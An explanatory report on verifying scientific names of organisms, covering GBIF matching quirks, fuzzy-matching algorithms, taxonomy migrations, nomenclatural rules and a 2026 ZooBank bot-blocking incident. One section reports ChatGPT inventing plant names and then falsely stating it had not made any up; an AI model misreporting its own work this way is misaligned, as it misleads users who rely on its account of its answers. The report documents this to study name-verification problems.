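The synonym, the bird name *Lalage newtoni*, comes from the documentation of GBIF2, a package for the Julia programming language. The match is exact because the taxonomy contains that spelling. The response marks the name as a synonym and gives the accepted name's key separately, as `acceptedUsageKey`. According to rOpenSci's guide, the R package returns only accepted names, but archived results from the same package include many synonyms, so a program should check the status itself.

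Those archived results come from the University of Jena's *Taxonomic name resolution*, a teaching notebook that ran 5,000 plant and 5,000 animal names through version 1. The lists date from April 2024 and were deliberately messy.

| Match type | Plant names | Animal names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `EXACT` | 4,550 | 4,408 | 8,958 |
| `FUZZY` | 138 | 282 | 420 |
| `HIGHERRANK` | 167 | 131 | 298 |
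| `NONE` | 145 | 179 | 324 |

A program that checked only for "match found" would have accepted 9,676 of the 10,000 names. For 718 of those, about 7%, the service returned a different spelling or a larger group.

Setting a minimum confidence wouldn't solve this. "Abies sp", which means an unidentified fir, matched the genus *Abies* with a confidence of 94, one point below the misspelled lichen *Porpidia contrapoenda*. Three queries that matched nothing, including an empty string, had a confidence of 100, so a program that accepted everything above 90 without checking the match type would have accepted all three.

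### A genus in place of an invented species

The name *Acacia contriva* may be a misspelling rather than an invention, but the service handles both the same way. It found no such species, so it returned the genus *Acacia*. *Penapis lusitanica* should likewise return *Penapis*, if the taxonomy lists that genus. That response would be true, including the classification as a bee, but it would not be evidence that the species exists.

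Higher-rank matches are not good evidence that a name is fake either. The Jena results include these:

- "Tapirus teqrestris" returned only *Tapirus*, although the lowland tapir, *Tapirus terrestris*, is a well-known animal and the query had one wrong letter.
- *Tylototriton daloushanensis*, a newt described in 2022, returned only its genus.
- *Acropora josephi*, a coral name published in 2007, returned only the animal kingdom, because the service had trouble placing the genus *Acropora*.

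GBIF's *New names*, a page of training material, gives newly described species as a typical reason for higher-rank matches. Such a match means only that GBIF's taxonomy has no entry for the species under that spelling.

The matching service also has a `strict` option, but it would presumably still return the genus *Penapis*. pygbif's *species module*, the documentation for GBIF's Python package, explains that the option blocks larger groups when the match is fuzzy but allows them when the match is exact, and *Penapis* is spelled correctly. A safer program would check that the result is a species and has the same name as the query.

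### An invented name "corrected" to a real one

Fuzzy matching can cause worse errors, because it returns a different organism. In 2014, rdmpage found 14,006 records of *Monerma*, a genus of grass, that all came from the sea. The original records read "Monera (bacteria)", and Monera is an old term for bacteria and similar organisms. GBIF's taxonomy had no entry called *Monera*, so the service matched the records to the grass, whose name is one letter longer. GBIF then made the matching stricter, and by 2015 the same query returned no match.

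GBIF's fuzzy matching can still return the wrong plant. abubelinha (2024), in *wrong matchType in species/match api call*, looked up *Brunella grandiflora*, a herb of the mint family. *Brunella* is an old spelling of *Prunella*, but the service returned *Brunellia grandiflora*, from a different family and order. *Brunella* is one letter away from both names, but fuzzy matching never changes the first letter, so it couldn't match it to *Prunella*. Adding the mint family to the query gave the right plant.

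The response also mislabelled a species as a higher-rank match, apparently because the parser had read "em", part of the author's name, as a third word of the scientific name. Match types are therefore not fully reliable, which is another reason to compare the returned name with the original.

Neither *Monera* nor *Brunella* was invented, but GBIF could also match an invented name to a real one that resembles it. Someone asking about the invented species would then get accurate facts about a real one, possibly with no sign that the name had changed.

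### Why a tie can produce no match

If the wasp and the conifer that share the name *Agathis montana* get the same score, GBIF returns neither as the main match. It lists them only if the request includes `verbose=true`. Adding the kingdom Plantae to the request breaks the tie by raising the conifer's score and lowering the wasp's.

GBIF can return no match for a familiar organism when its name matches several entries equally well. In *GBIF API*, a thread on GBIF's forum, a user looked up Apidae, the honeybee's family. Version 1 of the API returned `NONE` with a confidence of 100 and the note "Multiple equal matches for Apidae". The sunflower genus, *Helianthus*, had produced the same response in *Name API match endpoint* (2014), a bug report that GBIF resolved a month later. A program has to read the note to distinguish a name with several equal matches from a name with none.

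When entries tie for a binomial, GBIF may return a higher-rank match instead. When abubelinha looked up the fern "Dryopteris borreri Newman", two entries for that name and author scored 126 each but pointed to different accepted species, because taxonomists had divided the plants that Newman's name once covered. The entry abubelinha wanted had a slightly different author and scored 83. The service returned only the genus *Dryopteris*. Leaving out the author gave the expected species, although pygbif recommends adding an author to prevent ties.

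Supplying an outdated family with a name can also lead to a wrong match. In GBIF's *Issue 18872*, a 2016 bug report, a user had supplied the former family of the plant genus *Linaria*, the toadflaxes. That family no longer agreed with GBIF's taxonomy, so an animal genus also called *Linaria* scored higher. A developer told abubelinha in 2024 that the service now largely ignores an outdated family.

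A homonym doesn't always cause a tie. The Jena notebook's list of plants included the orchid *Triphora minima*, but the service returned a snail of the same name as an exact match with a confidence of 98. For a question about the orchid's habitat, that would be worse than no match.

### Measuring the difference between two spellings

Fuzzy matching needs a measure of similarity. The most common is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. Take *Penapis torva*, made up here from a Latin word for "grim". The closest real epithet in the genus is *toroi*:

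1. torva → toroa (replace *v* with *o*)
2. toroa → toroi (replace *a* with *i*)

The invented bee name is two edits away from *Penapis toroi*, a real bee, so a search that allowed two edits would suggest the real name as the correction.

Rees (2014), in *Taxamatch, an Algorithm for Near (‘Fuzzy’) Matching of Scientific Names*, aimed to find more misspellings while returning fewer wrong names. Taxamatch measures edit distance but counts swapped letters as one edit. For example, correcting "thuos" to "thous" in *Cerdocyon thous*, the crab-eating fox, takes two substitutions but only one swap. Taxamatch can also recognise swapped blocks of letters, as in "Panulirus" for *Palinurus*.

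It adds a phonetic check, which reduces each word to a rough code for its sound. The check replaces *ae*, *e* and *u* with *i* and then deletes repeated letters, so the shrimp genus *Penaeus* and the misspelling "Peneus" both become PINIS. For epithets, the check also ignores differences between endings such as *-us*, *-a* and *-um*.

Finally, Taxamatch applies rules that Rees developed from real misspellings:

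- The genus and epithet together may differ by at most four edits.
- Unless the words sound alike, at least half the letters must be right, and the first letter must match when a word has two or more errors.
- The program suggests more distant names only when it finds no close ones.

Taxamatch saves time by comparing the genus first and then only the epithets in similar genera. Checking one misspelled name against the 1.67 million species in Rees's database took 11 to 17 minutes with the improved edit distance alone, and less than two seconds with Taxamatch.

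Rees tested the methods on 2,859 misspelled species names. Recall is the share of misspellings for which a method found the right name, and precision is the share of its suggestions that were right. The figures are averages over three sets of names.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic code alone | 0.447 | 0.983 |
| Edit distance, up to 2 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Edit distance, up to 4 | 0.999 | 0.603 |
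| Taxamatch | 0.997 | 0.960 |

Taxamatch finds almost as many correct names as the loosest search and returns far fewer wrong ones. Part of this success may come from the choice of data, because Rees had used one of the three sets to design the rules.

Genus names on their own are much harder to match. Taxamatch's recall was 0.967 but its precision was only 0.423, so more than half of its suggestions were wrong. Short names are spelled like too many other names. *Hoho*, a small crustacean, and *Homa*, an insect, are each one letter away from *Homo*, and another 68 genera are two edits away.

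These figures don't measure how Taxamatch handles fabricated names, because every name in the test was a misspelling of a real one. For an invented name, every suggestion is wrong. *Penapis torva* passes all of Taxamatch's rules because it shares its genus with a real species, along with the first letter and three of the five letters of the epithet. *Penapis lusitanica* is less likely to be matched, because it is more than four edits from any of the four real species. The risk of a false match is greatest for short epithets in large genera.

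### How Global Names Verifier labels its matches

Global Names Verifier (GNverifier) checks names against many databases at once. It distinguishes several levels of match, which correspond only loosely to GBIF's (*Global Names Verifier*; GNverifier feature list).

| Level | What the program does | Closest GBIF type |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Finds the name as typed, with or without its author | `EXACT` |
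| Fuzzy | Allows for a small spelling error | `FUZZY` |
| FuzzyRelaxed | Allows for errors under looser rules | `FUZZY` |
| Partial | Removes the last or middle epithet and matches the rest | `HIGHERRANK` |
| PartialFuzzy | Does the same, but also allows for a spelling error | `HIGHERRANK` |

The program also has separate labels for viruses and advanced searches. It should return a partial match for both *Penapis lusitanica* and *Acacia contriva* after removing the epithet. The label "partial" makes it a little clearer than "higher rank" that part of the query went unmatched.

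GNverifier's default rules for fuzzy matching are stricter than Taxamatch's. Its *Explanation of Fuzzy-Matching Approach* describes how the program first removes the endings of epithets, then allows only one edit, because larger distances produced more false matches than correct ones. It doesn't fuzzy-match words shorter than five letters or single-word names. The rule against single-word names would have prevented the confusion of *Monera* with *Monerma*. Unlike GBIF, GNverifier can change a first letter, and it correctly matches "Odiantum" to the fern genus *Adiantum*.

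When several databases contain a name, GNverifier gives priority to those that people have edited. It classes the Catalogue of Life, an international list of species, as curated, and GBIF's backbone as only automatically curated.

### From GBIF's backbone to the Catalogue of Life

In 2026, GBIF replaced its backbone with the Catalogue of Life eXtended Release (COL XR) as the main taxonomy on its website. GBIF last updated the backbone in 2023 and will not update it again. COL XR contains more species, and GBIF expects to update it more often.

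The Catalogue of Life comes in two releases. Taxonomic experts check the Base Release specifically for the catalogue. The eXtended Release adds names to it by program from regional and national lists, digitised literature and other sources. It also includes groups that biologists have identified from DNA but not yet named. Banki and Plata reported about 17,500 sources in October 2025, up from 168 originally. By June 2026, the release had 61,504 sources and 7,851,869 records, according to Global Names' *Catalogue of Life XR*. Many of those records are synonyms, so the release covers fewer species than records.

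The larger release is better for finding obscure real species, but a match in it can be weaker evidence that a species exists. Its editors warn that adding names by program may introduce errors. The catalogue's website marks the added names with an "XR" icon, but a program that reads only the match type can't distinguish them from other entries.

The old backbone also contained entries created by software, including *Brunellia grandiflora*, the wrong answer to abubelinha's query. GBIF's software added the species because a conservation list included the subspecies *Brunellia grandiflora* subsp. *grandiflora*, and a subspecies has to belong to a species. The inference was reasonable, but the entry was not independent evidence that a taxonomist recognised the species. An entry in either catalogue also does not prove that anyone validly published the name.

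The switch is incomplete, and the answer to a query can depend on the tool that sends it.

| Tool | Taxonomy used unless the query specifies another |
|---|---|
| GBIF's website | COL XR |
| GBIF's API | Old backbone |
| R package rgbif, version 3.9.0 onwards | COL XR |
| R package rgbif, version 3.8.5 and earlier | Old backbone |
| Python package pygbif | Old backbone |

Waller (2026), in *Migration Guide*, announced the change to the R package in July and warned that some of the package's older functions still work mainly with the backbone. To use the new taxonomy through the API, a program must set the `checklistKey` parameter to the code for COL XR.

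A program that leaves it out searches a list from 2023. If a taxonomist described a bee in 2025, the backbone has no entry for it and returns at most its genus, as it would for an invented species. A name that taxonomists have since replaced may still come back as accepted.

Old taxon keys cause a different problem. The damselfly *Calopteryx splendens* has the key 1427067 in the backbone and Q2M4 in COL XR. An old link that searches GBIF's website for records under 1427067 now returns nothing, because the site looks for that key in COL XR. The species and its records are still there under Q2M4.

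## Meconopsis jiajinshanensis: a name that was never published

People discussing seed exchanges online used the name *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis* for what they took to be a new species of Himalayan poppy. No botanist had published the name, which Google's translation software had generated.

Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh, which reported the case in late 2024, traced the name to a page on iPlant.cn, a Chinese botanical website. The page gave the plant's correct scientific name, *Meconopsis balangensis* var. *atrata*, along with its Chinese common name. When Google translated the page into English, it turned the common name into *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis*. Botanists often add *-ensis* to a place name to mean "from", so the result looked like the scientific name of a poppy from Jiajinshan, a mountain in Sichuan.

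Unlike *Penapis lusitanica*, this name refers to a real plant. Someone who asks how to grow *M. jiajinshanensis* may well have a packet of *M. balangensis* var. *atrata* seeds. "I don't know of a species by that name" would be accurate, but the most useful reply would explain the mistake and suggest the real name. Fuzzy matching couldn't find that name, because *jiajinshanensis* and *atrata* are spelled so differently.

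### Why a list should keep names that are wrong

The Edinburgh garden coordinates the World Flora Online Plant List, a consensus list of flowering plants, conifers, ferns, mosses and their relatives. The June 2025 release contains about 1.65 million records (World Flora Online, 2025). The people who maintain the list call mistakes like *M. jiajinshanensis* "zombie names" because they keep coming back. Until now, most came from handwritten specimen labels or from software errors in converting scanned pages to text.

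Each zombie name wastes time. A taxonomist who writes a full account of a plant group has to trace every name in the literature to its original publication, and can't dismiss a name just because the databases lack it, since no registry is complete. If the people who maintain the databases deleted a zombie name after investigating it, the next person to come across it would have to investigate it again. They would therefore rather keep a record of the name and warn anyone who searches for it.

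For someone checking whether a name is real, such a warning is much better evidence than a missing record, since it means a specialist has already investigated. But a program that checked only whether the list contained the name, without reading the warning, would accept *M. jiajinshanensis* because of the record meant to stop people using it.

The Edinburgh staff fear that language models will add many thousands of these names to reports and datasets, and that later models will be trained on them. In *A user-centric framework for harmonizing scientific name usage*, Berendsohn, Bánki and colleagues (2026) also warn that names in recent literature may be AI inventions. The mistranslated poppy name shows that people will adopt such a name without checking it, though one case can't show how common the problem is.

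### What makes a plant name count

Botanists follow a code of rules that they revise at international congresses. IAPT's *Preface* (2025), from the International Association for Plant Taxonomy, introduces the current edition, known as the Madrid Code. Under these rules, a name comes into being through valid publication. For a new plant species today, the main requirements are roughly these:

- The name appears in print or in a suitable electronic publication, such as a PDF in a journal.
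- It uses the Latin alphabet and has the form of a binomial.
- A description comes with it, or a diagnosis, which states how the species differs from others. Either must be in Latin or English.
- The author designates a type specimen.

*M. jiajinshanensis* meets only the second requirement. An automatic translation of a web page doesn't count as publication, and neither would a seed-exchange list, which botanists have not accepted for new names since 1973.

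A name published without a description or diagnosis is a *nomen nudum*, or "naked name". A few remarks about the plant may not count as a description. When Siebold published the name *Musa basjoo* for a banana plant in 1830, he wrote that people on the Ryukyu Islands made cloth from its leaves and that it barely survived the winter. He didn't describe what the plant looked like, so although the plant existed, its name wasn't validly published until Miquel published it with a diagnosis in 1867.

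The rules also don't require the publication to be right. In 2013 the *Nordic Journal of Botany* put a paper online that named *Bauhinia saksuwaniae*. The publisher later retracted the paper, but the name is still validly published.

### Invalid names and synonyms

Zoologists use "valid" to mean something else. ICZN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, explain that an animal name is "available" if it meets the requirements for publication and "valid" if it is the right name for the animal. The terms correspond roughly as follows:

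| Status of the name | Plants | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the rules for publication | Validly published | Available |
| Right name for the organism (a registry's accepted name) | Correct | Valid |
| Synonym of an older name | Validly published but not correct | Available but invalid |
| Published without a description | Not validly published | Unavailable |

An "invalid" animal name can therefore belong to a real animal. In 1980, Nixon named a parasitic wasp *Trichopria isis*. Taxonomists treat that name as an invalid synonym of *Trichopria aequata*, which has priority because it dates from 1858. A model that treated "invalid" as "nonexistent" would wrongly refuse to answer a question about what the wasp eats.

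Under the botanical code, *M. jiajinshanensis* doesn't count as a name, so it isn't a synonym in this sense, even though people used it for a real plant.

### Published names without organisms

The Loch Ness monster has a scientific name, *Nessiteras rhombopteryx*. According to BBVA OpenMind, the naturalist Sir Peter Scott and Robert Rines published it in *Nature* on 11 December 1975. They relied mainly on two grainy underwater photographs that they thought showed a diamond-shaped fin about two metres long, and estimated that the animal was 15 to 20 metres long. Ohl explains in *Taxonomania* that Scott and Rines wanted the monster to qualify for legal protection in case it turned out to exist. A 1975 British law protected only threatened animals with both a common and a scientific name.

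The status of the name *Nessiteras rhombopteryx* is debatable. The zoological code excludes names for hypothetical concepts, and the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature gives this name as an example of one that is unavailable for that reason. It also notes that the letters can be rearranged to spell "Monster hoax by Sir Peter S". Ohl thinks there is a good case for accepting the name even though the monster does not exist, because Scott and Rines believed in it and did not present it as hypothetical. The Commission's position carries more weight, although an answer on its website is not a formal ruling.

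Two fleas from Nepal are a better example, because their description looked routine. The Austrian entomologist Hans Malicky had lost his post as editor of an entomological society's newsletter after trying to raise its standards. In 1969 he sent another of the society's journals an article under the pseudonym Otto Suteminn, describing *Ctenophthalmus nepalensis* and *Amalareus fossorius*. He had invented both fleas and their mammal hosts. The journal had no peer review and printed the article. Three years later the flea specialist F. G. A. M. Smit exposed the hoax, noting that the name of one of the supposed collection sites sounded like Austrian dialect for "cannot exist".

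Ohl writes that both names remain in effect, since the rules don't require a description to be believable. That is hard to reconcile with his view of another hoax, a squashed "pop-eyed frog", whose name he would exclude because its author meant to name something hypothetical. Malicky also knew that his fleas were imaginary, so their names may be less secure than Ohl suggests. Still, a database of published names could reasonably include them, and a model that found them there could then describe a habitat for fleas that don't exist.

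### ChatGPT and thirty British plants

The mistranslated poppy prompted the Edinburgh staff to try an early version of ChatGPT, which they call version 3. They gave it the English names of thirty British plants in the daisy family and asked for the scientific names. Some answers were obviously made up, so they asked again, adding "don't make up any names". ChatGPT replied that it hadn't, but more than half of the new answers were still guesses. These are some of them:

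| English name | ChatGPT's answer | What the answer refers to | Correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoolbred's hawkweed | *Hieracium shoolbredii* | The right plant | *Hieracium shoolbredii* |
| Wide-stalked dandelion | *Taraxacum platycarpum* | A dandelion from Japan and Korea | *Taraxacum euryphyllum* |
| Green-leaved hawkweed | *Hieracium viridiflorum* | Probably a misspelling of another plant's name | *Hieracium chlorophyllum* |
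| Beacons hawkweed | "Hieracium beaconsense" | Nothing | *Hieracium breconicola* |
| Fleshy-leaved hawkweed | "Hieracium fleshy-leaved" | Nothing | *Hieracium sarcophylloides* |

The second and third answers were invented in the same way as the fourth, by translating the English name into rough Latin, but they happened to match names that botanists had already used. Such matches are quite likely in genera this large. *LCVP, The Leipzig catalogue of vascular plants* lists 19,300 names in *Hieracium* alone, and its compilers could not work out which species 5,781 of them belong to.

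Checking names against a registry would not catch these lucky guesses. A lookup would expose "Hieracium beaconsense", but *Taraxacum platycarpum* would pass because it is a real species. To find the mistake, someone would have to check whether the species grows in Britain or whether its English name is wide-stalked dandelion.

The Edinburgh staff did not intend this as a serious assessment, and the model is now several generations old. Later tests give a better idea of what has changed.

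### Tests from 2026

Peregrym, Kozak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing ChatGPT for taxonomic and floristic studies*, tested ChatGPT on plants from Asia, Australia, Europe and the Americas. It still made up literature, misidentified species and handled synonyms inconsistently, but it did better at identifying the genus and editing text. They conclude that botanists can't rely on it for independent research. This conclusion covers many tasks, including drawing maps and recognising photographs. Any such assessment also dates quickly because OpenAI often replaces the model behind ChatGPT.

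*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Long-Tail Plant Taxonomic Knowledge with PTTB-600* (2026), posted in July, reports better results. It tested 31 models on 600 questions in Chinese, counting different modes of the same model separately. The models could not search the web. Every model answered at least 197 of the 200 general botany questions correctly. The six best models also got at least 97% of the 300 ordinary specialist questions right, but their scores on the 100 questions about obscure plants ranged from 63% to 90%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, answering 587 of the 600 questions correctly.

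Question format made a large difference to scores. Every model scored at least 299 on the 310 multiple-choice questions, but scores ranged from 111 to 277 on the 290 questions where models had to supply the answer. One of those 290 questions described a plant whose fruit has persistent teeth and nearly equal, threadlike ribs. The answer was *Ostericum*, a genus in the carrot family, and all 31 models got it wrong. Some answered *Oenanthe* or *Chaerophyllum*, which are real genera in the same family, so a registry lookup would not have caught those errors.

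Models also did better when they reasoned before answering. In all 11 comparisons between two modes of the same model, reasoning added 20 to 65 correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models abstain less, which is compatible with this result because every question in the plant benchmark had an answer. As with Uryu's test on Red List species, the scores don't show whether a model would notice an invented name.

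### Why lists disagree about real names

Checking a name against a good list doesn't always settle which plant it refers to. In *The big four of plant taxonomy*, Schellenberger Costa and colleagues (2023) compared the four main global lists of vascular plants (including ferns, conifers and flowering plants). The lists gave identical information on only about 60% of names. They differed more for high-latitude plants than for tropical ones, and much more in some families than in others.

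Many such differences are legitimate. Taxonomists can follow the same rules and use the same publications but disagree about where one species ends and the next begins, so one list may accept two names while another treats one of them as a synonym of the other.

A list can also differ from its own earlier versions. Richard-Bollans, Allkin and colleagues (2026), in *Storing accepted scientific names alone can lead to misinterpretation of botanical data*, studied what happens when someone replaces a plant's original name with the accepted one and throws the original away. One of their examples is the grass *Panicum nitidum*:

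1. In 2022, the World Checklist of Vascular Plants treated *Panicum nitidum* as a synonym of *Dichanthelium dichotomum*. Someone building a database then would have stored the record under *D. dichotomum*.
2. By 2025, the checklist treated *Panicum nitidum* as a synonym of a different species, *Dichanthelium nitidum*.
3. *D. dichotomum* was still an accepted name, so looking it up again would not reveal that the record now belonged elsewhere.

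A name X can lead to Y in the old version, and Y to Z in the new one, even though looking up X directly in the new version doesn't lead to Z. Richard-Bollans and colleagues counted how often this happened in two lists.

| | World Checklist, October 2022 to May 2025 | World Flora Online, July 2018 to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Names tested | 1,359,750 | 1,051,028 |
| Led to a different accepted name | 13,303 (0.98%) | 63,676 (6.06%) |
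| Led to a different species | 6,826 (0.50%) | 18,911 (1.80%) |
| Led to a different genus | 718 (0.05%) | 2,741 (0.26%) |

The 6% for World Flora Online covers more than twice as many years as the 1%, so the figures don't show that it is six times less reliable. Most of the differences are fairly small, such as a change from a species to one of its varieties. But updating the stored names with every new version didn't help, because the original name was already lost. Richard-Bollans and colleagues recommend keeping the name exactly as the source gave it and looking up the accepted name only when someone needs it.

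Even the original name can be ambiguous if it has homonyms. The World Checklist has eight entries for *Artemisia rupestris*, and without the author's name it may be impossible to tell which one a source meant.

Of the 371,192 species names that World Flora Online accepted in 2018, about 12% were no longer accepted by the end of 2024. A tester who used the 2018 list as an answer key would mark a language model wrong for giving the newer name. Whether a name has been published is more stable than whether it is accepted, because an accepted name that becomes a synonym is still published.

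### A single register of names

The Edinburgh staff see an official global register as the only real remedy for invented names. If every published name had to be in it, a name's absence would be strong evidence that nobody had published it. Taxonomists could then dismiss *M. jiajinshanensis* without searching the literature.

Mycologists must already register a new fungal name for it to count. For plants and algae, the Madrid Code sets up only voluntary registration, which IAPT's *The Madrid Code* (2025) lists among its important new rules. Botanists can register a name after publishing it, and the registration number doesn't affect whether the name is valid. Even a well-run plant register could therefore lack a valid new name. Zoologists have their own official register, ZooBank.

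One objection is that a central list would restrict scientific judgment. The zoological code includes a promise not to interfere with how taxonomists classify animals, and an official list of accepted species would put pressure on them to agree. This is a good argument against imposing one classification, but a weak one against a register that records only who published which name and where. Berendsohn and colleagues, however, cite a global survey that found broad support for a shared species list among taxonomists and the people who use their work.

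The practical objections are harder to answer. Botanists have been publishing names since the 1750s, and until someone added the old ones, a missing record would be weak evidence that a name was never published. Berendsohn and colleagues report that long-term funding is lacking. Compulsory registration would also make naming a species depend on a working database. Even under its voluntary system, the Madrid Code allows a committee to set aside the registration requirements if a register stops working.

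A register wouldn't help against hoaxes like the Nepalese fleas, whose names did appear in a journal. It also wouldn't stop language models from inventing names, though it would make them easier to catch. Making registration compulsory for plants would need another change to the code. Any amendment needs at least 60% of the vote, and botanists will next consider amendments in Cape Town in 2029 (Klopper, Muasya and Smith, 2025, *The Madrid Nomenclature Section*).

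## ZooBank in August 2026: a refused lookup that looked like a missing name

Zoologists record new animal names in ZooBank, the official register. On 28 August 2026, a program run by a consultancy called Tesseract Academy requested 50 ZooBank records, and the website returned "404 Not Found" for every one. All 50 records existed. The site was blocking automated programs it did not recognise, but the 404 responses made the records look missing.

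The measurements come from *An open ontology for biodiversity registers* (2026), a research note by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, which updated and corrected it over the next three days.

### What ZooBank registers

ZooBank opened in 2008 and belongs to the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature. It records new animal names, the publications that introduce them and their authors. Each record has a permanent identifier, which authors often print in their papers. *Revealing the diversity of Parasmittina Osburn, 1952 (Bryozoa, Cheilostomatida)*, a paper on small marine animals, explains that readers can see its record by adding the identifier to ZooBank's web address.

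Registration is compulsory only for electronic publications. Under ICZN's *Article 8. What constitutes published work*, an electronic publication counts as published only if it is registered in ZooBank and contains evidence of the registration. Tesseract Academy describes this as a duty to register each new name, but *Amendment of Articles 8, 9, 10, 21 and 78* (2012), which introduced the rule, requires authors to register only the publication. The Commission had first proposed compulsory registration of names. It changed the plan partly because it would have been confusing if a paper's unregistered names did not count but its other naming decisions did.

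A real animal name can therefore be missing from ZooBank. Krell and Pape (2015), in *Electronic publications need registration in ZooBank to be available*, describe several ways this can happen:

- The name appeared on paper, and nobody registered it.
- The author registered the name before publication but never added the publication date. ZooBank hides such records from the public, although the name still counts.
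- The name is a new combination, the binomial that results when taxonomists move a species to another genus. ZooBank doesn't register these. Linnaeus called the great white shark *Squalus carcharias*, so its current name, *Carcharodon carcharias*, is a new combination.

ZooBank probably lacks most animal names. In *BioNames*, Page (2026) reported about 4.5 million different names in a database that links animal names to the papers that introduced them. ZooBank had 527,127 records in August 2026, about 12% as many. The databases don't count exactly the same things, but that can't explain such a large gap.

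### Fifty requests, before and after approval

Tesseract Academy took its 50 addresses from ZooBank's own records. On 28 August, all of them returned a 404, as did every other part of the site the consultancy tried except the homepage. The API also returned a 404, so a program that searched by name instead of identifier would have failed too. On the same day, the consultancy retrieved all 10 records it requested from a register of marine species and all 5 from an index of plant names. It concluded that ZooBank's links were broken.

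One part of ZooBank's system really was broken. The separate server that supplies the whole register as a download was also returning 404s. The consultancy wrote to ZooBank's registrar and raised the problem on GBIF's issue tracker. The registrar rebuilt the server on 29 August, though he said the work was already under way. By the next morning the download worked, but the 50 addresses still returned 404s. The consultancy reported in an update that the register's content was back but its links were still broken.

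Hours later, the registrar told the consultancy that this was wrong. After years of attacks that flooded the site with traffic, ZooBank had installed a system that combines a test for human visitors with a list of approved internet addresses. The system refused programs whose addresses were not on the list and sent them a 404. The registrar added the consultancy's address at about 20:45 UTC, and the consultancy repeated its test from the same machine with the same command.

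| Time on 30 August (UTC) | Address approved? | Records retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | No | 0 of 50 |
| 22:52 | Yes | 50 of 50 |

Two of the 50 needed a second attempt because the first had stopped at a redirect to the secure version of the site.

This is strong evidence for the registrar's explanation, since the consultancy knew of no other relevant change between the two tests. However, the consultancy could not repeat the refusal from a second unapproved address. ZooBank's notices support part of the explanation. In 2025, ZooBank warned visitors that the site was "experiencing extremely high demand". By August 2026, according to Tesseract Academy, its pages carried a notice about a system for blocking robots. The consultancy had saved only the status codes from its first tests, so it couldn't tell whether the refusals had included the same notice.

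### A 404 for real records and a success code for fake ones

A status code is a three-digit number that a website sends with each response. A 200 means the request succeeded. Mozilla's *403 Forbidden* explains that a 403 means the server understood the request but refused it. Site owners may send a 404 instead to avoid revealing that something exists, which the web standard quoted in API Handyman's *Choosing HTTP status codes Series* also allows. A 404 doesn't indicate whether the absence is temporary or permanent, according to Mozilla's *404 Not Found*.

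The standard therefore allowed ZooBank's 404s, and the consultancy had read too much into them. But ZooBank's published records are public, so it had no need to hide whether a record existed, and a 403 would have made the problem much easier to identify.

The consultancy also found the reverse fault. When it requested an unregistered identifier using the link format of ZooBank's records, it received a 200 status code because the site redirected the request to a search page, which loaded successfully. The registrar confirmed the fault and said he intended to fix it.

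| Identifier | Program not approved | Program approved |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 404 | 200 |
| Never registered | Not tested, presumably 404 | 200 |

For links in this form, the status code depended on who sent the request, not on whether the record existed. The page text was more useful. When an identifier had a few stray characters at the end, ZooBank displayed "No Results for" followed by the identifier. A program that checked only for a 200 status code would have missed this message.

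Other databases have also blocked legitimate users while trying to keep out bots. In June 2026, the staff of Arctos, a database of museum collections, were blocking tens of millions of internet addresses. *Arctos security and ongoing bot attacks* acknowledges that they were "certainly inadvertently blocking legitimate traffic". Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories* reports that defences against bots at research archives have also shut out indexing services. A program that looks up names automatically resembles the traffic these defences are meant to stop.

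### A copy from March 2025

A program that can't reach ZooBank may be able to search a copy instead. GBIF keeps one, but the version it held until 30 August 2026 dated from 28 March 2025.

GBIF's copy of ZooBank had been out of date before. GBIF's *New source datasets* (2017) reported that ZooBank had joined with 175,775 names. Pyle and Döring (2017), in *ZooBank*, described that copy as a single export made on 14 January 2017, which regular updates would eventually replace. GBIF later received updates, but they stopped in spring 2025. Tesseract Academy found that 64 consecutive attempts to fetch a new copy, starting on 26 April 2025, had failed. GBIF's dataset page gave no warning that the copy was old.

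The next attempt succeeded on the evening of 30 August, after the registrar had rebuilt the download server.

| Copy of ZooBank | Date of the copy | Records |
|---|---|---|
| ChecklistBank, a public store of species lists | 9 January 2023 | 399,326 |
| GBIF, before the update | 28 March 2025 | 478,746 |
| GBIF, after the update | 30 August 2026 | 527,163 |

The old GBIF copy had about 91% as many records as the new one, but it contained none of the names that zoologists had registered in the previous 17 months. Someone looking up a newly described bee could not have found it there, though the gap would not have affected a search for a bee registered in 2020. The overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to whether a copy is good enough for a particular question.

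Even the new copy differs from ZooBank's download, which had 527,127 records. GBIF rejected three of them because they had no name, then created 39 entries for larger groups mentioned in other records. It kept two other records without names and now lists each as an accepted genus whose name is a single full stop.

The update also doesn't reach GBIF's old backbone, so names first registered in 2025 will stay missing from searches that still use it.

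### Four meanings of "no result"

When a lookup finds nothing, the cause may be any of four things, and each justifies a different reply.

| What happened | Reply it justifies |
|---|---|
| Nobody has published the name | "This doesn't appear to be a published name." |
| The registry doesn't cover the name | "I found no record in this registry, but it lacks many real names." |
| The copy is out of date | "There was no record as of March 2025, but the name may be newer." |
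| The request failed | "I couldn't check this name." |

The first reply needs the most evidence. The registry has to be nearly complete for the kind of name in question, the copy has to be current, and the request has to have worked. Registries come closest to being complete for new fungal names, because registration has been compulsory for them since 2013, as *A common registration-to-publication automated pipeline for nomenclatural acts* explains. If someone says that a mycologist named a mushroom in 2020 and the official registers have no such name, the name is probably invented or invalid. A beetle name's absence from ZooBank would be much weaker evidence against that name.

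A gap in coverage can produce a wrong result instead of an empty one. In *Taxa without GBIF identifier instead link to GBIF page of Galerida theklae*, a user of the wildlife-recording website iNaturalist reported a fault in its links to GBIF. The ant *Camponotus atricolor* and a hoverfly had no entry in GBIF's backbone, and their links led to the page for the lark *Galerida theklae*.

A failed request is no evidence of whether a name exists. One way to detect the failure is to look up a record known to exist. Tesseract Academy did this unintentionally, because its 50 addresses came from ZooBank's own data. When all 50 failed, the cause could not be missing names. A program that had looked up only *Penapis lusitanica*, the invented bee, would have received the same 404 and might have treated it as proof that the bee was fake.

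### How likely is a missing name to be fabricated?

Suppose that the request worked and the registry has no record of the name. The chance that the name is fabricated depends on two quantities:

- f is the share of queried names that are fabricated.
- c is the share of queried real names that the registry holds.

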